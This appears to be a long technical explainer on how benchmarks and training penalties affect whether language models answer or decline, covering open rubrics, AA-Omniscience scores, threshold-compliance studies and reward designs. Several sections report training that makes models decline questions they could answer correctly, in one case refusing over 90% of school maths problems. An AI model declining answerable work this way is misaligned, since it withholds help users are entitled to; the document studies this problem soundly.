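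The drop of 0.10 amounts to about 430 correct answers. Without a stated rubric, the check is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors to make up for that loss. At most 29% of the original replies were wrong, so even if the check had removed every error, it would have improved the score only if the penalty per error were above about 0.34.

Stating the rubric by itself didn't make the models cautious enough. The models that scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, as reported earlier, had been told the penalty but didn't have the consistency check.

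The case study shows that accuracy grading can penalize a safeguard that does not reduce accuracy under an open rubric. But it covers only one safeguard and one kind of question, and it tests finished models. It is still unknown whether developers would train more cautious models if the major benchmarks adopted open rubrics.

### Most users don't state a penalty

People who ask an assistant when a bridge opened don't usually add that a wrong year loses three points, a limit the researchers acknowledge. A model could follow every threshold in a test and still choose a poor one when the user gives no instructions.

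Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it does in real use. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. But a company that builds a product on a model often knows more about these than the benchmark's designers do. It could put a threshold in the product's standing instructions, and a model that had learned to follow thresholds in tests might follow that one too.

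Open rubrics also classify every response as correct, wrong or declined. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy", since some errors are worse than others and a model can express doubt without declining, by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant. They defend three categories as an improvement on two because the third leaves room for "I don't know". For longer answers, they suggest that the score could reflect the number of errors, so that a biography with one false date would score higher than one with ten.

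### AA-Omniscience and the net score

Some benchmarks already penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The models have to answer from memory, without search tools, and another language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

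100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

This is the penalty scale with L = 1, multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always declines scores 0. A partially correct reply also scores 0. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, the grader should mark "25" as partially correct. A model can therefore avoid a penalty by giving a less precise answer, but that scores no more than declining.

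Jackson and colleagues tell the models to answer only if they are confident, and add that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. This would be good advice for a penalty of any size, so a model can't infer from it that the threshold is 0.5, which an open rubric would state.

Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but add that no model came close to declining everything. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Scores were low partly because the researchers tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was difficult.

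Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The next table compares it with four of the earlier models. The approximate numbers of correct and wrong answers per 100 questions were calculated from the published results. The last column shows what the same answers would score with a larger penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
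|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 40 | 13 | −67 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 5 | −57 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | −6 | −50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | −10 | −108 |

Gemini 3 Pro led because it gave more correct answers, even though it answered nearly everything and got about 40 questions in 100 wrong. At L = 3 it would fall to third among these five, and Claude 4.5 Haiku would lead despite having the fewest correct answers. The last column shows that the choice of penalty can decide which model ranks first, but it isn't a forecast, because the models might have declined more often if the instructions had stated a penalty of 3.

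Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model can do well on this measure simply by declining to answer. In an April 2026 Artificial Analysis ranking, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By June, the lowest rate listed was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model could achieve that rate while answering very few questions correctly, as long as it declined almost all the others.

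In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, in which the main result is called the net score. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Gemini 4 Carbon nevertheless reached 54, the highest score when Tom's Hardware published *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model can raise its net score by knowing more as well as by making fewer errors, so the score alone can't establish the headline's claim that Gemini 4 Carbon is the model least likely to hallucinate.

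A score of 54 means correct answers exceed wrong ones by 54 per 100 questions, so at most 23 can be wrong. The same answers would score at least 8 points at L = 3, where all five models in the table would score far below zero. At L = 9, they would score more than declining every question only if fewer than seven in 100 were wrong.

The net score now counts towards a leaderboard that developers use in their publicity. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in its main Intelligence Index. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described the index as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. OpenAI included it in the launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If developers try to climb leaderboards,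 as Kalai and colleagues assume, they now have some reason to make their models decline when unsure. The higher net scores don't prove that developers are doing this, since newer models may know more.

Artificial Analysis has also changed an existing benchmark, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. For its Decision Index, it takes the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline.

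## Whether people and models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric states the penalty for an error, but a model may ignore it. A model complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its probability of being correct is above that threshold. On the five-question pool at L = 3, a compliant assistant answers the 0.95 and 0.8 questions and declines the other three, so its abstention rate is 60%. An assistant that declines three questions at random has the same rate, and so does one that declines the same three whatever the penalty. The abstention rate alone therefore can't show that a model complies.

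A tester learns more by changing the threshold and keeping the questions the same. If a compliant assistant's beliefs stay fixed, raising the threshold never makes it answer a question it had declined, so its coverage falls or stays level. An assistant that declines everything also passes this check, so the tester also has to look at which questions it answers.

A model can follow the stated penalty and still score badly, because its estimate of how likely it is to be right may be wrong. The frontier models in the *Nature* case study scored below zero, and overconfident models could have done so even if they had followed the penalty perfectly.

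### People who are allowed to decline

People may depart from the threshold because they dislike risk. A student with an 80% chance of being right under a penalty of 3 gains 0.2 points on average by answering, but has a one-in-five chance of losing three points. A risk-averse student may leave the question blank for a certain zero, and the examiner can't tell that blank from one left by a student who doesn't know the answer.

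This can also produce score differences between equally knowledgeable groups. On a four-option exam with the usual penalty of a third of a point for a wrong answer, a student who has narrowed a question down to two options gains a third of a point on average by guessing. Over 30 such questions, a group that always guesses would average 10 points more than a group that always skips.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid people to judge which of two answers to a question about a short story was correct. The researchers tested whether reading arguments for both answers helped the judges, and found that it didn't. They also let the judges abstain. They first set the bonuses so that a judge who was less than about 60% sure would earn more on average by abstaining, then raised that threshold to about 75%.

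Under the stricter scheme, judges who saw no arguments abstained on 23% of first judgments, up from 8%. Correct answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3%, and wrong ones from 17.1% to 13.7%. If the questions were equally hard under both schemes, about 77% of the answers these judges held back would have been right, so on average they would have scored better by answering, even with the stricter scoring. Among judges who saw arguments, about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right, so abstaining improved their scores on average.

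The judges were reluctant to abstain under the first scheme partly for social reasons. Several said in a survey that they didn't like to appear indecisive, or that they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. So when Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses, they also reminded the judges that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. Either the new bonuses or these messages could have caused the rise in abstentions.

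### One added line against a change of threshold

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, independent researcher Dongsun Moon tested language models, varying the stakes and the message separately. Moon used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They came from three stages of post-training in four model families with public training recipes: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each model had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

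The prompts used the bracketed rule from the *Nature* case study, which states the threshold and gives the same amount of credit for abstaining. Some prompts added a line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

| Stated threshold | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
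| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention by about 71 percentage points. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, whereas following the rule would have raised it.

Models also made inconsistent individual decisions without the line. They answered at a higher threshold after declining at a lower one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. A compliant model with fixed beliefs could not do this, though Moon notes that stating a threshold might change a model's beliefs and that some reversals could be noise.

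The flat rates with the line are harder to interpret. A model whose confidence in nearly all its answers was below 50% would comply by declining them at every threshold, but it would be badly underconfident. Using calibrated estimates of the same models' chances of being right, Moon could release answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were correct.

A rate of 93% also leaves little room for an increase. But four other open models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points between the two thresholds.

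Moon tried several other wordings at a threshold of 0.75, or a penalty of 3:

| Instruction | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The bracketed rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The bracketed rule alone | 20% |
| The penalty in points, with 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" below 75%, with the credit in points | 35% |
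| Say "I don't know" if you do not know, with no threshold | 55% |
| The bracketed rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The "I abstain" line gives the model a way to decline and restricts the form of its reply. The restriction alone doesn't seem to cause the increase in abstention, since asking for a short reply lowered it. The same models could look reckless or extremely cautious depending on which one of these wordings a benchmark used.

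### Applying the rule to a known probability

To comply, a model has to find an answer, estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) investigated where this goes wrong. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four-option questions under different scoring rules. Under the most extreme rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still declined only 6% to 42% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

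The researchers then replaced the question with a pure gamble on one of four boxes, and the same models declined 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evaluate a simple bet, but mostly failed to do so while also working on a science problem.

Splitting the work into separate requests helped when the penalty for errors was high. In the first request the model answered the question, in the second it rated its confidence in that answer, and in the third it received both and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, this raised GPT-4o's average score from −3.21 to −0.05, and the average across the six models from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt left the six-model average at −3.43. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate requests. All of these scores were still below 0,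 the score for declining every question.

Wu and colleagues found that models calculated an expected score far more often when they decided whether to answer in a separate request. Without that calculation, a model could be too cautious as well as too bold. In one reply, a model with 95% confidence and a penalty of 8 decided that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering would have gained 0.55 points on average. Separate requests lowered the average score when guessing raised the expected score, because the models still declined some questions. For example, if a correct answer scores 4 points and a wrong one −1, a model should never decline a question with four options, because its best guess has at least a 25% chance of being right.

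Moon made the comparison step easier by telling the model its chance of being right. Each prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct (for example, 80%), and gave the rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure, a model that switches exactly at the threshold scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, although a model that responds gradually can also score well below 1. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

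Removing the question and answer, which left only the probability and the rule, raised the average to 0.182. That fits the gambling result, but the average is still low. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, this may be partly because they gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, so it more likely failed to apply the threshold.

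### Using the model's confidence

A model can report useful confidence figures without acting on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99% to get the best expected score. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence stayed about the same.

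The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale that divides the points by 1 + L. All ten models improved but still scored below 0, the score for declining every question, so most of the benefit came from giving fewer answers. On the easier GPQA questions, GPT-5-mini's score averaged over all penalties rose from 0.252 to 0.320, because the stated confidence helped to select answers worth keeping.

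The prompt may have contributed to the lack of abstention. It gave the scores for answering and abstaining, but then included the instruction to "provide your best answer". Wang and colleagues also tried a second version with an instruction to abstain if not confident enough. This had almost no effect, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer. Moon's results show that a single line like this can make a large difference.

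There is also evidence that models use an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded the confidence of four large models on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The models were more likely to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, as it answered. Adding a pattern typical of its confident answers made it abstain less, and subtracting the pattern made it abstain more.

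In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it and abstain if the rating was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the rule exactly. According to Moon's account of the results, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being correct.

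The two studies' results may differ partly because the models were given different tasks. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and the steps for applying it, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analyses because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, which removed the model that behaved most like those in the other study.

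### Moving the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid relying on the model to make the comparison. Moon told each checkpoint to answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether its answer was true. The model's probability of replying "true" served as a confidence score, which Moon converted to an estimated chance of being right with the help of already graded answers. A program released the original answer only if that estimate was above the threshold. The next table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, giving the average score on the credit scale relative to declining everything:

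| Threshold | Coverage, line | Coverage, program | Score, line | Score, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

When a program makes the comparison, coverage can't rise as the threshold rises. The program's advantage in score was clear at a threshold of 0.5, too small to be sure of at 0.75, and tiny at 0.9. At 0.5, the advantage probably came from answering more questions, since the program was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer once Moon compared equal numbers of answers.

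These results also depended on graded answers from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the program answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. It scored lower than it would have by declining every question, and 0.071 points below the "I abstain" line. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the line at a threshold of 0.5. A developer whose users ask harder questions than those in the calibration set could therefore release too many wrong answers without noticing.

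### Penalties, payments for declining and missing answers

A compliant model would respond to any change in the threshold, whether it comes from the penalty or from the reward for declining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the rewards, asked for their confidence and gave them five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In their main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so the threshold was 0.7. They found that the reward for declining had the strongest effect on the models' choices.

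Moon reads their results as showing far less sensitivity to the penalty. Moon's own experiment also rewarded declining, yet raising that reward barely changed how often models declined. Both findings would make sense if models respond to whether declining is rewarded but respond little to the size of the reward.

Zong and colleagues made the model guess after each refusal to see whether it would have been right. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so its refusals were far from random. But the answers it did give earned an average of 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 for declining, because 35.5% of them were wrong.

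Simply telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of questions it answered from 97% to 29%, which Zong and colleagues regard as too low. Under the stated rewards, however, those answers would have earned 0.56 points each, so the more cautious model would have scored higher overall. The same instruction failed more clearly with Llama 3 8B, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

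In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), Kim and Jung removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told the models that a question might have no correct option and that they could abstain, then varied the penalty for a wrong choice. On questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly in every run with all the options present, it still chose a wrong option 13.1% of the time at a penalty of 0.5, 12.8% at a penalty of 1 and 13.2% at a penalty of 2.

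These flat rates are weak evidence against compliance. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, so under the three penalties answering was worthwhile if the chance of being correct was above only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that mistakenly gave a remaining option a 40% chance of being correct would comply by choosing it under all three penalties.

The instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt stated the penalty but left out the warning that every option might be wrong, GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12.8% to 23.5%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 9.1% to 31.2%. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the warning gives the model information about the options as well as encouraging it to abstain.

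### Training on examples with a stated threshold

Moon also tried to teach the final OLMo 3 model to comply by training it on examples rather than with a penalty. The examples came from 2,276 trivia questions, and each showed the model answering or saying "I don't know" according to its estimated chance of being right. Each prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, told the model never to abstain, or gave no rule.

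The trained model did not interpolate sensibly to 0.3 and 0.75, two thresholds it had not seen. It answered 31% of the test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many. At 0.75 it answered 1%. The training examples may have caused some of this. In those for 0.9, the model answered only 3.3% of the questions, so training on them came close to teaching it to always decline.

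In a later run, Moon trained the model on examples with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Coverage fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the model scored better than declining everything at two unseen thresholds, 0.4 and 0.6. It still failed a test Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one. This run also used 50% more examples, so the extra training may have helped as much as the extra thresholds.

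In both cases the learned caution was fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made the model answer about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75.

Moon separately trained OLMo 3 to state calibrated confidence, so that a program could apply the threshold. In two of three attempts, the trained model reported 29% confidence for almost every answer. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where they produced positive scores at 0.75, although Moon ran each only once on that model. The failures on OLMo 3 therefore don't show that training can't teach compliance.

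### Model size and wording

Wording can't explain all the differences between models. Moon's checkpoints and the frontier models in the *Nature* case study received the same bracketed rule, but only the frontier models clearly abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Size may be part of the reason. Moon found that in three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.15.

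However, that ability didn't carry over to the model's own answers. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-14B's abstention by only 3.4 points. Larger models weren't consistently better at declining in Kim and Jung's test. Qwen3-8B chose a wrong option on 9% of the questions it could normally solve, compared with 10% for GPT-5 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 5, although nearly a quarter of Qwen3-8B's replies were unusable.

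Wording had large effects at every model size the researchers tested. Changing it raised abstention in Moon's small checkpoints from 9% to 91% at a single threshold, and more than tripled Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of invalid choices. The flat results for Wang and colleagues' newer models could be due to the request for a "best answer", a real insensitivity to penalties, or both. Testing Moon's wordings at several thresholds on a frontier model would help separate these explanations, but none of these studies did so.

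## What training on the penalty does to a model

The wording of the instructions affected how often the models in the last section declined, but the size of the penalty had much less effect. A developer can instead apply the penalty during training, so that the model doesn't have to read it or calculate with it. Several groups have cut wrong answers this way while keeping most of the correct ones. In other experiments, a similar reward made models decline questions that they could almost always answer correctly.

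### Telling "I don't know" apart from a wrong answer

A two-way reward gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same score, as in the earlier GRPO example without a penalty. If a group contains only refusals and wrong answers, every reply has an advantage of 0, so the update can't favour the refusals.

With a three-way reward of 1 for correct, 0 for declined and −1 for wrong, the refusal in that group has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer has −1, so the update makes declining more likely. If the refusal had been paired with a correct answer, its advantage would have been −1 under either reward. The three-way reward therefore encourages declining on questions the model gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model gets right.

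Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained open models with this reward, which corresponds to a penalty of L = 1. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and a language model acted as the checker. These are the results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B, which also received retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
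| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitating reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The two-way reward produced the most correct answers, but the model trained on it almost never declined. The three-way reward produced 3.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions but also 20.1 fewer wrong ones, so it gives the better result when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.18.

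The new refusals were mostly on hard questions. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% of the questions and got the rest wrong. The model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all the questions wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which changes the confidence threshold:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
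|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward and that 0.5 makes models abstain too much. But their score uses L = 1, for which a reward of 0 sets exactly the right threshold. The last column, calculated from their results, shows that the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best when the penalty for an error is three points. Unlike most of the models that were only told about a penalty, these models declined more as the threshold rose.

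Other kinds of training can also make a model decline too much. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught a model to say "I don't know" wherever none was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that model declined 91.3% of the questions and answered only 2.4% correctly. Before this training, the model had answered 83.0% correctly, and the model trained with the three-way reward reached 84.6%. Some of the refusals may have been sensible, because this kind of training also seems to have made the model worse at mathematics. A model trained to imitate reference answers, without any refusals, got only 16.3% of the problems right.

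### The hallucination tax

The loss of refusals under a two-way reward also appears in mathematics, where developers often use right-or-wrong rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them problems with no answer. For example, one puzzle about a run of consecutive whole numbers no longer included the fact that the run started at 1. The researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, the models declined at most 2% of the unanswerable problems in the main test. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax and report that training could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%.

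They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. After this training, the three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, declined 73%, 90% and 75% of the unanswerable test problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 5 percentage points in all four models. It fell by 3 to 10 points on a harder set of competition problems, although that set has only 40 questions.

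This training had no penalty for wrong answers. On a problem with an answer, a wrong reply and an unnecessary refusal both scored 0. Suppose a model sees a 10% chance that a problem is unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable. Declining scores 0.1 points on average and answering scores 0.9p, so declining is better only if p is below one ninth. A model trained on this reward therefore mainly learns to notice missing information, and has little reason to decline a problem that is merely hard.

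The models also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens live, and the three larger ones did so 70% to 99% of the time. But Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics and science problems, so the results don't show whether the models had started to decline ordinary factual questions too.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still declined only 1% of the unanswerable test problems after the extra training. This may be because it hardly ever said "I don't know" during training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces.

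### Full marks for "I don't know"

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) went to the opposite extreme and gave declining the same reward as a correct answer. Under their "binary retrieval-augmented reward", a language model checks each reply against documents from the web. The reply earns 1 point if this checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1 point.

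This sets the confidence threshold at 1, so a model that maximized only the reward would decline whenever its confidence was below 1. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL term to keep the model answering. They argue that the model can most easily increase its reward while changing little by keeping its correct answers and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know".

The mathematics of their training objective supports this argument. At its optimum, each reply's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL term, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Correct answers and refusals have the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same, while wrong answers almost disappear if β is small. Here are two invented questions:

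| Question | | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Before | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| | At the optimum | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Obscure | Before | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| | At the optimum | 29% | 0% | 71% |

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and can adjust the model's response to each question separately, which real training can only approximate. It still explains how the model could learn to decline mainly on questions it used to get wrong, even though the reward never favours a correct answer over a refusal.

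Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on prompts from real conversations and tested it on PopQA and GPQA, with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The shares of correct answers in the next table, and the refusals before training, follow from the error rates and accuracy that they report:

| Test | | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
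| | After training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | Before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| | After training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

When the researchers told the trained model always to give its best guess, it got 20.6% of PopQA and 48.8% of GPQA right, slightly more than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. The difference between its forced and voluntary scores suggests that few of the answers it withheld would have been correct, about 5% on PopQA and 17% on GPQA. These estimates are rough because the instructions differed, and random guessing on GPQA would get 25% right.

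This balance depended on the training settings. With a KL weight of 0.001, the model earned high rewards by writing very short, uninformative replies, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any of ten tests of general ability dropped by more than 10%, so the published results don't show how longer training would have changed the model.

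### How a model can slide into silence

Che and colleagues analyse what happens when training continues and the answers a model gives lose points on average. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let g be the average number of points it gains by answering instead of declining:

g = p − L(1 − p).

The expected reward is then ag. Training changes a indirectly, by raising or lowering a score v that the logistic function converts to a probability:

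a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of answering, 2.2 gives 90% and −2.2 gives 10%. For a small change in v, the change in a is a(1 − a) times as large, so the effect of v on the expected reward is

a(1 − a)g.

If g is negative, this pushes v down and the model answers less. The push weakens as a approaches 0, because the factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that rarely answers also produces few answers for the checker to score, so training provides little information about whether answering would score better than declining.

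A developer might expect the KL term to pull the model back towards its starting behaviour. If v₀ is the starting score, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to a is v − v₀. Since v affects the divergence only through a, its slope with respect to v is a(1 − a)(v − v₀). Subtracting this with weight β gives the total push on v:

a(1 − a)[g − β(v − v₀)].

The same factor multiplies the push from the reward and the pull back towards answering, so both fade as the model stops answering. The KL term also penalizes never answering only slightly. At a weight of 0.001, it would subtract only 0.0023 points if the model in the earlier example, which started by answering 90% of the time, stopped answering entirely.

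### Two kinds of question and one shared setting

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half its questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is about 0.82. Answering scores an average of 5.5 × 0.9 − 4.5 = 0.45 points per question on the first half and 5.5 × 0.2 − 4.5 = −3.4 points on the second. The best policy is to answer the first half and decline the second.

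If each question had its own score v, training would raise it for the well-known questions and lower it for the others. Now suppose one score controls them all. Its average gain is (0.45 − 3.4)/2 = −1.475, so training lowers the chance of answering every question, including those with a positive gain. This table follows the slide from a starting answer rate of 90%, with a KL weight of 0.001:

| Answer rate | Average reward | Push towards declining | KL pull towards answering |
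|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.33 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.74 | 0.37 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | −0.15 | 0.13 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | −0.015 | 0.015 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1% | −0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.000009 |

The KL term is far too weak to stop coverage from falling. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. Measuring coverage on questions the model is known to answer well would reveal the problem.

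Once answers are rare, the answer rate also falls more and more slowly. In this example, the rate by then is roughly 1/(1.475t) after training time t, so reaching 0.1% takes about ten times as long as reaching 1%. The average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Che and colleagues prove a similar law, under further conditions, for models that can partly tell their questions apart.

They also simulated this pool with a model that receives a noisy signal of which kind of question it faces. With a strong signal, the best policy would answer about 47% of the questions. After long training with a penalty of 4.5, the simulated model declined every question. With a penalty of 1 it didn't, because its average accuracy of 0.55 was above the threshold of 0.5. The break-even penalty for this pool is about 1.22.

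The model in the simulation couldn't use even a strong signal because the signal was bounded. The signal passed through a function with values between 0 and 1, so the weight on it limited how far it could raise one question's score above another's. Once answers were rare, that weight grew slowly. Che and colleagues show that such a model can eventually recover by learning to answer the questions worth answering again, but this may take a very long time. When they removed the bound, the simulated model recovered fully within the same training time.

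Reversing the KL divergence would stop the fall in the answer rate, but in this example, with a weight of 0.001, it would do so only at about 0.06%, which is too low to be useful. The usual version averages over the current model's replies, so missing answers add little to the divergence when the model has nearly stopped answering. The reverse version averages over the starting model's replies, so it grows without limit as the answer rate approaches 0.

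### How GRPO can change the penalty

GRPO has a further problem when answers are rare, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose a group of 16 replies to the bridge question contains 15 refusals and one wrong answer. With L = 3, the average reward is −0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the wrong answer's advantage is −3.87. With L = 9, the average and standard deviation both triple, and the advantage is still −3.87. If the one answer is correct instead, its advantage is 3.87.

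When only one of G replies gives an answer and the rest decline, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average push toward answering is (2p − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive whenever p is above one half. In such groups, GRPO therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the developer chose.

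If a model is right 70% of the time on a question and the penalty is 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should decline. When answers are rare, GRPO encourages them anyway. As answers become more common, more groups contain several of them, so the chosen penalty matters again and GRPO starts to discourage answering. If the question has its own score, its answer rate settles where the two effects balance, at very roughly one answer per group, so the rate depends on the group size.

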